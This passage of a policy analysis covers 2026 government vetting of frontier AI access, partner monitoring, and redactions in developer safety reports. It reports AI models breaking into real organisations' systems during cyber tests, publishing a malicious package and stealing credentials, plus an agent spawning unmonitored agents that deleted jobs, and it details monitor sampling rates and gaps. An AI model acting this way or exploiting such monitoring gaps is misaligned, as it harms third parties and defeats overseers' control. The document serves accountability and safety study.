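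By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to major models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for research. It did not say whether the government had demanded any of this in return for lifting the controls. On 12 June it had argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

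### The approval of GPT-5.6 Sol's customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, the day the government partly restored Mythos 5. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), the company said it had shown the government its plans beforehand and, at the government's request, was starting with a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026), citing Bloomberg, described a stronger government role, with officials approving access customer by customer. OpenAI's wording is compatible with this, but also with OpenAI choosing the customers itself and sending officials the list. If officials could remove a name, they share responsibility for any refusal. The names OpenAI proposed and the government's response to each would show how much officials decided, but OpenAI had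 not named even the customers who received access.

OpenAI's own safety rules don't explain the restriction. The company said Sol remained below the "Critical" cybersecurity level in its framework. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not put together a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI did say it was phasing the release partly because tests can't capture every way of using a model.

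Officials were approving customers before they had completed the order's framework for selecting them, which was due by the start of August. The framework therefore doesn't explain the restriction either. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" without a law, a process or oversight.

OpenAI was formally free to refuse. It said that it agreed because this was the best path to a wider release within weeks, but that this kind of government process should not become the long-term default. However, its main competitor had just lost two models to a government letter. The Next Web argued that this precedent gave the voluntary order "teeth", and OpenAI very likely took it into account. The restriction was temporary, and ordinary users can now use Sol with standard safeguards.

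### CNBC's report and the official denial

On 17 July CNBC reported that the arrangement was becoming permanent. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was dictating which companies and other organisations could use the latest models. The Next Web, in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, took this to mean that the partner lists of Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak would need explicit government approval from then on.

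The Next Web also reports that a White House official said companies take part voluntarily and officials don't "provide approvals for AI releases". The official was talking about whether a company may release a model, while CNBC's sources were talking about who gets it. A government could vet customers, leave the release date to the developer, and still truthfully say that it doesn't approve releases.

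By June the government had approved organisations for Mythos 5 and, according to several reports, customers for Sol. These approvals support the sources' account, but the developers' later terms support it less. Anthropic's terms since October mention government review only for Specialized Access, and OpenAI's listed factors for Daybreak don't include government approval. There may be unpublished approvals, but judging by the public evidence, the government has a say over some partners but not over every list.

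On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent test. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, criticized the policy, warning that America would lose the AI race if it slowed itself down with rules that other countries would not follow.

### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

In the same week, the White House launched Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Section 2 of the order had called for, where government and industry could handle software flaws found with AI. AI models can find flaws faster than people can fix them, and several organisations may scan the same code without knowing it. Under the order, the clearinghouse coordinates the scanning, checks that reported flaws are real, decides which ones need patches first, and helps distribute the patches.

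CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reported that the Treasury runs the clearinghouse with help from CISA, the Defense Department, critical infrastructure operators and open-source software providers. Officials worked with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute on a system for receiving reports, and the system was already in use. A senior official said that Gold Eagle would also use restricted models such as Mythos to find flaws itself.

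None of these tasks involves approving a developer's customers. The claim that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies could use new models comes from an unnamed source who spoke to CNBC. The order covers the selection of trusted partners in section 3, separately from the clearinghouse.

Gold Eagle's announced task does not include an approval role, but the source may still have been describing something real. Coordinating scanning and approving access might overlap because the Treasury, the NSA and CISA are responsible for both, so the same officials might handle them together. A body that coordinates scanning would also want to know who has the best scanner.

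### The trusted-partner list

By September companies badly wanted to join the government's trusted-partner programme. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", because members get the most advanced models before the public does. It also reported confusion about the programme outside the administration.

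It is easy to see why. The order gives the purpose of early access but no criteria, and it doesn't say whether a company should apply to the government, apply to a developer or wait for an invitation. It also leaves several practical questions unanswered:

- whether a partner approved for one developer's model can use another's;
- whether approval carries over to the next model;
- whether existing Glasswing partners count as trusted partners.

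A security-testing firm that applies to Anthropic for Red Team Access knows which certificates to send, but the order gives it nothing comparable to prepare. The firm could wait or hire a lobbyist, which rewards good connections.

A separate provision of the order covers organisations that would struggle to get onto any such list. It directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". Policy researchers had called defenders of this kind critical but immature.

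### The confidential framework

The agencies finished the framework for reviewing models by 1 August, as the order required. Two days later, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

The order had told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Yet on the morning of a White House briefing on 4 August, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details, people familiar with the plans told Semafor. Anthropic, however, said it had worked with the government for ten weeks on the approach behind the order. At the briefing, officials told a handful of companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event to promote it, according to Semafor.

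Little is publicly known about what the White House's AI vetting plan contains. People familiar with the plans expected it to resemble the tests the government was already running. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one specific provision, an exemption for cheaper models that anybody can download.

CBS News noted in September that the government and the companies don't have to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place. The public knows that OpenAI submitted GPT-6 Astra for review because its chief executive, Sam Altman, chose to say so. He called the process "productive".

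On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the Center for Democracy and Technology and 26 other organisations asked Trump to publish the framework. The signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that the government might have good reasons to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security. But they said it had a duty to disclose the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details, and that Congress needed this information to write its own rules. Protect Democracy, a non-profit, had already sued for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

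The letter also argued that secrecy helps the largest developers. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, made the same argument and noted that the White House had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. A company that has read the framework can plan a launch around the review and prepare the evidence officials want, while its competitor has to guess whether its model is covered and what a review would cost. This matters most to a company with one important product and little money to get through a delay.

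The argument is weaker for some open-source developers, because the reported exemption would leave them with no review to prepare for. But the exemption would apply only to lower-cost models, and a company that hasn't seen the text can't tell which models qualify. Secrecy may also defeat the framework's purpose. Semafor reported that industry figures worried that companies left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about.

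The government has a good reason to keep the benchmark's tasks secret, because developers could train their models on published tasks and attackers could learn from them. But it could publish the length of a review, the criteria for trusted partners and who signs the decision without revealing the tasks.

### Access from abroad

Foreign organisations have had the least certain access. The June directive barred all foreigners, and when the government eased its restrictions on Mythos 5, it started with US organisations. Foreign members of Glasswing were still waiting for access at the end of June, even though Anthropic had chosen them and they had presumably met its security requirements.

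In September the government went further and asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to British testers until it had reviewed the models itself, according to a Politico report summarised by CNA. Politico cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior official. The White House reportedly wanted to make sure that American models were secure before companies shared them with partners. Stan (2026) quoted a blunter reason, "Because they're American companies", in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

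The request affected the UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Delaying the institute's access could mean that a model reaches customers before one of the few outside bodies able to examine it has done so, whereas a delay for a bank means only that it gets a useful tool later.

Less than three weeks later, the administration again allowed American developers to give the institute early access, according to the Telegraph (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). Reuters carried both stories but got no immediate confirmation from the White House or the companies either time. If the reports are right, the government closed and reopened an important channel of outside review without publishing a decision.

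Putting American systems first makes some sense for a government that has to defend them, but the advantage is limited because much of the world runs the same software. When Microsoft uses a restricted model to fix Windows, a hospital in Leeds gets the patch too. The hospital doesn't get the same help with flaws in its own systems, because no American partner has a reason to look for them.

### Changes since October

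In early October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force". Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* says the force has 120 days to report on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) says the force had started work by 16 October, so its report should arrive around mid-February 2027. The force has told developers to report security incidents, and its reported charter includes the question of whether the law should require this.

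On 3 December officials met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of the year, and aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. These steps could improve checks on developers, but none of the announced commitments covers how the government chooses trusted partners.

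### Selection by government or by developers

If developers choose their partners, the government can question the choice from outside. In Bovens's terms, the developer is the actor and the government can be its forum. Once officials help choose, they become actors too, and someone else has to hold them to account. The four accountability questions therefore also apply to the government.

The government has better information for judging who should get access than anyone else outside the company. It can test the model, its intelligence agencies tell it about attackers, and it could compare different developers' partners. But little of this information reaches anyone who might check the government's own choices.

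The developers do better than the government on standards. Their criteria have gaps, but applicants can read them, and outsiders could apply parts of Anthropic's October rules. The government has published no criteria for trusted partners beyond the general purpose stated in the order. It could easily publish some, and until it does, nobody can show that it has treated two similar companies differently without good reason.

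The government has far more power than a customer or a journalist to demand information from a developer, because a company that refuses may fear another directive. Congress can question the government, but the order gives Congress no special role in reviewing partner lists, and Trahan's complaint suggests that at least some members felt left out in June.

The government took two models offline within hours, on evidence that Anthropic and some outside experts considered weak. If officials turn down a deserving hospital supplier, the order gives it no right to sue. A developer that turns down the same supplier also owes it little, but the supplier can try a competitor. When the government approves customers for both leading companies, one refusal could deny the supplier access to both companies' models.

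The strongest argument for government selection is that officials don't profit from the sale. The government doesn't need Amazon's investment or CrowdStrike's subscription, and it has a duty to rural hospitals that will never be important customers. But the government has its own interests. The NSA breaks into foreign computers and helps defend American ones, so it may not want every flaw fixed quickly. Politicians can also reward friends and punish critics. Some of Trump's allies have openly blamed Anthropic and its chief executive for the need for closer scrutiny, so a published rule would protect the company and also protect the government from suspicion.

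Joint selection also lets each side blame the other for a refusal. A developer can tell a rejected applicant that the government said no, while the government says it doesn't approve releases. The government's role is therefore easiest to defend where it is narrow and declared in advance. Anthropic's Specialized Access comes fairly close to this. Officials probably know things about attacks on critical systems that a company can't, and applicants know that the government will review their case. But applicants still don't know what the government will look for, or whether it was the government or the company that turned them down.

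## Monitoring partners, contractors and test suppliers

After a developer or a government approves a partner, somebody has to check how people use the model. Approval covers an organisation, but the users are its employees, and the developer's own contractors and test suppliers often have access too. The three best-documented monitoring failures all happened among Anthropic's contractors and test suppliers, not its approved partners. They are well documented partly because Anthropic has disclosed so much about them, so they don't show that its rivals monitor better.

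### The chain of access

Monitoring starts with the developer's own staff. In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, a written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic uses automated monitors to check its staff's use of the models after the fact. For the most common agent tools, one monitor checks all of the model's reasoning. A second monitor checks 25% of the more consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2% of other traffic in which a model uses tools, and about 0.02% of everything else. Researchers then review about 50 cases a week by hand.

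This monitoring did not cover some staff. One employee, whose AI use Anthropic did not log, gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other unmonitored agents, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this.

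A cloud platform puts another company between the developer and the partner. OpenAI, for example, offers Daybreak through Amazon's Bedrock service. OpenAI still must approve each Bedrock customer, who then arranges access with Amazon. If the model runs on the platform's computers, the developer sees only what the platform passes on. OpenAI's help page for Daybreak does not state which company keeps the records on Bedrock, which looks for misuse, or how quickly one must warn the other.

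Partners who deal directly with OpenAI control part of their own access. An owner of the partner's account must turn on Daybreak for each project that will use it, which can take about 15 minutes to take effect. The project's programs then connect to the model with an API key, a secret code that identifies the project. GPT-6 Cyber also requires the partner's internet address to be on an approved list, so a stolen key alone is not enough to gain access.

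OpenAI can tell from the key which project sent a request. If several employees or programs share the key, only the partner's records can show who was responsible. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, estimated that thousands of people at Anthropic's first partners could probably use Mythos Preview (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). That was an outsider's guess, but it suggests how many logins a list of about 50 organisations might involve. Anthropic's Red Team Access is limited to 75 users, which makes monitoring easier.

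Some of OpenAI's automatic checks still apply to approved customers and can block a request, slow it down or send it to a different model. In May OpenAI also said it would pair GPT-5.5-Cyber with misuse monitoring, but it didn't describe the monitoring. Such checks are limited because an attack on a server can look the same to OpenAI whether or not the server's owner has agreed to it, while the partner is more likely to know if the owner has agreed.

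Developers also hire contractors, for example to write and rate the conversations that help train a model. If workers can reach the model from a contractor's computers, those computers are a vendor environment. Evaluation suppliers, who test models for dangerous abilities, often need a version with its safeguards switched off, and they run it in their own sandboxes. Attackers can steal access keys even from careful testers. METR disclosed in August that one of its API keys had been stolen, although that key only gave access to public models.

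The table gives a simplified picture based on the published terms and the incidents described below. Individual contracts may differ.

| Link in the chain | Who holds the credentials | Who keeps logs | Who can spot misuse | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's staff | Developer | Developer, with gaps | Developer | Developer |
| Cloud platform | Customer, through its account with the platform | Platform, and the developer if the platform shares them | Platform, and the developer for any traffic it sees | Platform or developer |
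| Partner | Partner's administrators | Partner, and the developer unless it has agreed to zero data retention | Developer for suspicious requests, partner for work on systems it has no permission to test | Partner or developer |
| Partner's staff | Employees, sometimes with a shared key | Partner | Mainly the partner | Partner for one person, developer for the whole account |
| Developer's contractors | Contractor's workers | Developer and contractor | Developer and contractor | Developer or contractor |
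| Evaluation suppliers | Supplier | Supplier for network traffic, one or both for the model's transcripts | Supplier, and the developer if it has the transcripts | Supplier or developer |

### What a developer can't see without stored data

Under zero data retention, a developer can still check each request as it arrives, but an attacker can spread the work over many requests that each look harmless. In its August report, Anthropic cited this as a reason for moving towards 30-day retention on its most capable models, according to ai.rud.is. It also wanted to protect customers from thieves who use a customer's stolen account to attack that same customer. Anthropic said it had seen such attacks and had caught several of them only by comparing many requests over time.

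Stored data also lets a developer look again after learning that a check has failed. Anthropic did this in both the July and August cases below. It could not do this for a customer whose data it had not kept.

Anthropic's 30-day retention default already applies to its Mythos models, with some temporary exceptions. OpenAI treats retention separately from Daybreak approval, so customers with zero data retention keep it, but they must set up "Private Safety Processing" before using GPT-6 Cyber. OpenAI's help page doesn't explain what that is. The name suggests a way to check requests without storing them normally, but outsiders can't tell whether it can connect requests made days apart.

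Partners have good reasons to dislike data retention. They may be sending the model unreleased source code and getting back descriptions of unfixed flaws, and a month of that data from 200 organisations would be valuable to attackers. According to ai.rud.is, some heavily regulated customers will probably leave Anthropic over the change. As a compromise, partners could store the data themselves and let the developer inspect it after an alert, but a dishonest partner could tamper with it.

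Thirty days may also be too short. The earliest of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July had gone unnoticed for about three months. If a partner's misuse of Mythos went unnoticed for that long, Anthropic would have deleted most of the evidence unless something had led it to save a copy. Storing logs also achieves little if nobody reads them, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler has pointed out.

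### The unauthorised access to Mythos Preview

On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a handful of people in a private online chat group had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used this person's access and guessed where the model was hosted based on Anthropic's past habits. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the information behind the guess to a data breach at another supplier, Mercor, which recruits people to give feedback on AI models.

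The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. Its members said they were only exploring, and Bloomberg reported that they hadn't used the model for cyberattacks. The group still had access when the story came out. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments".

Anthropic's August risk report describes what was probably the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors. They had obtained an API key by exploiting a flaw in a platform for collecting training data, and used it to reach models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them the contractors could use Mythos Preview without the filters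 that block help with biological weapons.

No published account connects this incident to Bloomberg's story. But the month, the model and the type of supplier match, and two weeks is exactly the time between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the Bloomberg report. The tip may have been a reporter's request for comment. However, Bloomberg described a chat group that included one contractor, while the risk report mentions only contractors. If the incidents are the same, the report leaves out the other people in the group.

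Anthropic says that it contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the route the same day. It found that nobody had taken the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), reached customers' data or broken into its main networks. Anthropic responded quickly once it received the tip, but its own monitoring had missed two weeks of unauthorized use.

Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the biological risk to be low. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, agreed that a weapons project was unlikely and worried more about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The published accounts don't say how many people used Mythos Preview, how much they obtained from it, or why a data-labelling platform could access the company's most restricted model.

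### The evaluation runs at Irregular

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. The tests ran in the environment of Irregular, an evaluation supplier. According to Lowenstein Sandler's summary, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs across three incidents.

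According to their prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the machines connected. In four of the runs, the fictional company that Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real one, extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

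In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs packages to test them for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials stolen from that company to get further into its systems. The model had considered that the attack might be real, but reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation. In the sixth run, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into an application, but stopped when it identified the target as real.

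Anthropic found all this by searching old transcripts. It began the search because OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's own models had attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. Anthropic started its review two days later and notified the affected organisations within days. It said that neither it nor Irregular had known about the open connection. The victims hadn't noticed the incidents either, and the earliest dated from April.

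Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its earlier work on monitoring had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". It had watched some high-risk tests in real time, but had mostly run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Sampling is a poor way to find rare events. ai.rud.is reports that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher estimate of misalignment risk all occurred in the type of traffic that was sampled at 0.2%. A monitor that picked 0.2% of the 141,006 runs at random would have read about 282 of them, with roughly a 1 in 84 chance of including any of the six affected runs. The real monitor may sample single exchanges instead of whole runs, which would make it more likely to read some part of an affected run, but that part could easily look harmless.

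Five days after Anthropic's disclosure, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from tests in which it had deliberately given the models internet access. It had run one challenge 122 times in late July, and in ten of those runs a model took unauthorised action against real targets. Of the 19 separate actions, Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published its risk report on 14 August, which shows that a developer may have to rely on its tester to find out what its own model did.

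Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after the incidents. It resumed them with a set of practices that it has asked every organisation testing such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to:

- The tester runs the model in a sandbox without internet access by default, keeps the API keys outside it, and verifies the configuration before each evaluation.
- Before the real test, the model itself looks for ways out of the sandbox under close human supervision.
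- The tester confirms that the task can be solved, because a model that faces an impossible task is more likely to look for other routes.
- Each prompt sets out the permitted targets and actions as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", which may turn out to be false.
- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time, ends any run that goes out of bounds and alerts a person.

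These practices directly address the known causes of the Irregular incidents. But Anthropic's list doesn't set a deadline for the tester to report an incident, or give Anthropic a right to inspect the tester's systems to check that it follows the practices. Anthropic was still working on similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5, which also runs without cyber safeguards. Partners had been using that model since June.

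Much about the July case remains unknown. Greg Casar, a member of Congress, sent Anthropic a list of questions in August. After receiving a reply, he complained in a second letter that Anthropic had not released the logs or specified which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered (Casar, 2026). He asked again whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July, whether anyone had collected network logs, and who was responsible for reading them. If the logs existed, someone with no knowledge of AI could have found the open connection in April.

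Casar also objected to Anthropic's assurance that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the incidents, because nobody outside the company can test this claim without the logs. Anthropic had promised a lightly redacted transcript and was planning an independent review by METR. METR's main list of publications up to 5 November does not include such a review.

### The contractors without biological filters

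The largest of the three failures lasted eleven months. From May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with its biological filters, until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. The Next Web, thezvi and ai.rud.is all take both figures from Anthropic's August risk report.

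They also agree that the cause was a setting, intended for internal use, that turned off the filters on the contractors' traffic. The same setting turned off the records of what the filters would have flagged, so the traffic never reached reviewers. The lack of flags looked the same as if the filters were running and had found nothing, and apparently nobody at Anthropic asked why 50,000 people had never triggered them.

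Vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these workers. The company wrote that many vendors could not have screened out even fairly unsophisticated attackers, and conceded that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have been hired by one. The vast majority of the workers could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating prepared answers.

None of the three accounts explains how Anthropic discovered the gap. The gap closed in the same month that the stolen API key came to light, and both involved the same platforms, so one investigation may well have led to the other. Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the workers had typed during the period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of those, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, which left 62. Staff read all 62, plus a random sample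 of 30 of the deliberate tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have served either a harmful or a harmless purpose.

Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short and serious help with a weapon would probably take weeks of repeated use. The second point is sensible, but it makes the first less reassuring, because somebody could spread a long project over many short conversations, and the average worker produced about 2,660 exchanges. The search by Sonnet 5 is better evidence, but its value depends on how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 would miss, which the three accounts do not report.

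Anthropic disclosed the gap in August, about four months after closing it. It also corrected its first risk report, which was published in February while the filters were still off and had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. Anthropic now rates the risk at that time as "low" instead of "very low". The company said the discovery made it think similar undiscovered problems were more likely, and thezvi agreed that this was the right concern. Nobody forced Anthropic to publish this embarrassing account. But METR's listed reviews of the August report cover its sections on misalignment and automated research, while both contractor incidents are in the section on chemical and biological weapons.

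### What supplier-risk standards would add

Companies had trouble with their suppliers long before AI, and the remedies are well known. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to managing security risks from suppliers, Special Publication 800-161, revised in 2022. It draws on a much larger NIST catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53. Private companies generally don't have to follow either document unless a contract or regulator requires it. *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos* (Underhill, 2026) recommended several of the same measures the day after Bloomberg's story. Five of them are relevant to these cases.

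**Least privilege** means people can access only what their job requires. It would probably have prevented the April incident or made it much less serious, since somebody who labels data for an older model doesn't need Mythos Preview. Underhill also suggests granting access only for as long as a task lasts.

**Per-person credentials** give each user a separate login, so the developer can tell from the records who did what. If one contractor misbehaves, the developer can remove that person without shutting out the whole vendor. Separate logins would also have helped in the review of the 133 million exchanges, because a reviewer could have followed one worker's conversations over several months. It isn't clear from the published accounts whether Anthropic could do this.

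**Audit rights** let a customer inspect its supplier's systems or send someone else to do so. An inspector at Irregular could have checked in about a minute whether a test machine could reach an outside website.

**Deadlines for reporting breaches** require a supplier to warn its customer within a fixed time. They wouldn't have helped at Irregular before July, because Irregular hadn't yet noticed anything to report. They matter more when somebody notices a problem but doesn't pass it on. According to Casar, an OpenAI team saw signs in late May of the trouble behind the Hugging Face attack, but nobody escalated it. The companies that Claude attacked had no contract with Irregular, so Lowenstein Sandler advises businesses to check whether their agreements require notice of incidents that start at somebody else's supplier.

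**Removing departing workers' access** is difficult at this scale. Under NIST's catalogue, suppliers are expected to tell the customer, within a set time, when somebody with credentials leaves or changes jobs. With 50,000 feedback workers at various vendors, some presumably leave every day. None of the three cases is known to have involved a former worker, but that would be hard to rule out without an up-to-date list of workers.

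Anthropic now requires several of these controls, such as background checks, for outside organisations that apply for Red Team Access. Until April, people at a labelling vendor could talk to Claude without biological filters after whatever screening the vendor did. Anthropic may have tightened its rules for vendors since then. If it hasn't, an attacker would probably find it easier to get a job at a vendor than to qualify for Red Team Access.

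NIST's standards also have a gap, because they mostly assume that the threat is a person. At Irregular, every human had permission to be there, and the intruder was the model. Per-person credentials and background checks don't protect against that. Anthropic's practices for testers, such as letting the model try to escape before the real test, address this risk better than a traditional supplier audit would.

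### Records that would show whether monitoring works

An outside reviewer can't judge monitoring from a description of it, since on paper the biological filters were running all along. The reviewer would need records from each party in the chain. The table lists the main records and what developers are publicly known to have shared with anyone.

| Record | What a reviewer could check with it | What developers have shown |
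|---|---|---|
| List of everyone with credentials, including contractors, with dates of issue, last use and removal | Whether former staff still have access, and whether people can reach models they don't need | Nothing public |
| Share of each type of traffic that monitors read, including partners' and contractors' | Whether whole groups of users go unwatched | Anthropic has published the shares for internal traffic |
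| Alerts, who reviewed them, how long it took and what followed | Whether anybody acts on a warning, and whether a monitor has gone silent | Anthropic has given the number of internal cases reviewed each week |
| Results of planted tests | Whether monitors notice misuse that somebody stages on purpose | Anthropic and OpenAI have let outsiders test the monitoring of their internal agents |
| Original transcripts and network logs from incidents | Whether the developer's account is accurate and complete | Anthropic promised one redacted transcript but did not give Casar the logs |
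| Supplier contracts and inspection reports | Whether suppliers have duties, and whether anybody checks them | Nothing public |
| Times of first misuse, discovery and cut-off | How long misuse lasts before somebody stops it | Anthropic has given approximate times for the April and July cases |

OpenAI has disclosed more about its worst incident than the table suggests. It published a full technical report on the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, and METR published its own investigation, so METR evidently saw some of the records. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes cases of misuse by ordinary customers from December 2025 to August 2026, involving its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Case studies like these show that monitoring catches some people, but not how many it misses.

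Planted tests come closest to measuring how well monitoring catches misuse. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed, according to ai.rud.is. In October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI and had also found new weaknesses. Both exercises tested the monitoring of AI agents inside the developer. A reviewer could run a similar test with a partner's account or a contractor's login, carrying out forbidden but harmless tasks and timing how long it takes for someone to contact them. No developer is publicly known to have allowed this.

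## What safety reports leave out and how redactions are justified

Most of what the public knows about Anthropic's monitoring failures comes from the company's own reports. Developers leave material out of such reports, often for good reasons, and readers then have to judge the developers' claims without it. How well readers can do this depends largely on how developers handle the omissions.

### Four ways to withhold information

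Marked redactions are the easiest omissions to notice. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists "7.7 [Appendix redacted]" between an appendix on protection levels and one on the security of model weights, which starts on the same page as 7.7. Readers can tell that Anthropic withheld a whole appendix, including its title. They might guess from the neighbouring appendices that it deals with security, but they can't confirm this or tell how long the original was.

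A developer can also publish a summary in place of a finding. Anthropic (2026) still hosts a 2024 overview of its planned security controls, which it kept general to avoid weakening its defences. Readers of a summary learn what the developer concluded or intends, but not how strong the evidence is. Summaries are more useful if they include claims specific enough for a later tester to contradict, such as "the filter blocked 95% of our test attacks" rather than "the filter performed well".

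If a report doesn't mention an incident and marks no redaction, readers can't tell whether nothing happened, the developer didn't notice, or the developer noticed and kept quiet. thezvi thought somewhat better of Anthropic after reading its August 2026 report, provided the company wasn't "silently omitting the worst of it". Reading the report more closely can't settle whether it was. Asking the developer questions works better, because an incomplete answer at least shows where information is missing. Casar complained in his second letter that Anthropic hadn't fully explained how one of its models had tried to obtain funds, or how close it came to succeeding.

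Sometimes a developer withholds an entire document, and outsiders usually learn that it exists only because somebody else mentions it, as with the White House's confidential framework for testing models. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists assumptions that METR had asked Anthropic to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. METR confirmed that Anthropic had completed the list but couldn't publish the answers, so readers don't know which assumptions Anthropic confirmed.

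### The usual grounds

Developers mostly give one of five reasons for a redaction. An outsider can check some of them without seeing the text.

| Ground | Typical content | What an outsider can check | What only a reader of the full text can judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse risk | Steps of an attack, ways past a filter | Whether the flaw is already public or has a fix | Whether the passage would really help an attacker |
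| Security | Defences around the model's weights, gaps in monitoring | Whether the developer says it has since replaced those defences | Whether an intruder could use the details |
| Trade secrets | Training methods, a model's size or cost | Whether the developer or a rival has already published similar details | Whether a competitor would gain anything |
| Privacy | Names of employees, testers or customers | Whether the gap is much longer than a name | Whether the remaining details would identify somebody |
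| Law | Classified or export-controlled information, contract terms | Whether the law exists and covers this kind of information | Whether the passage falls under it |

Legal reasons for a redaction are the easiest to check as long as the developer names the law, except when the reason is a contract. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) counts contractual obligations to third parties as a legal reason to redact, and a developer can create such an obligation by promising a partner secrecy. It could then leave out something embarrassing about the partnership and truthfully say that a contract requires the omission.

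Redactions made for privacy are also fairly easy to check, because a developer can usually replace a name with a job title. Blacking out a whole page to protect one person's privacy is therefore suspicious. Redactions made for misuse risk, security or trade secrets are much harder to check, because whether they are justified depends on details that only the full text contains.

A redaction can be harmful even when the reason given for it is true. For example, a description of a training method can be a real trade secret and also reveal that the method went wrong. A reviewer therefore needs to ask both whether the stated reason is true and whether the missing passage would change a reader's view of the risk.

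### Anthropic's own rules

In October 2024 Anthropic said its policy was to publish key information about its tests, "not including sensitive details". The current version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 8 July 2026, is more specific. Anthropic promises to keep redactions in its public risk reports to a minimum and to disclose the existence of each one. It aims to add a brief reason, but warns that this will often be "very high-level". The policy lists four grounds for redaction (law, intellectual property, public safety and privacy) and says there may be others.

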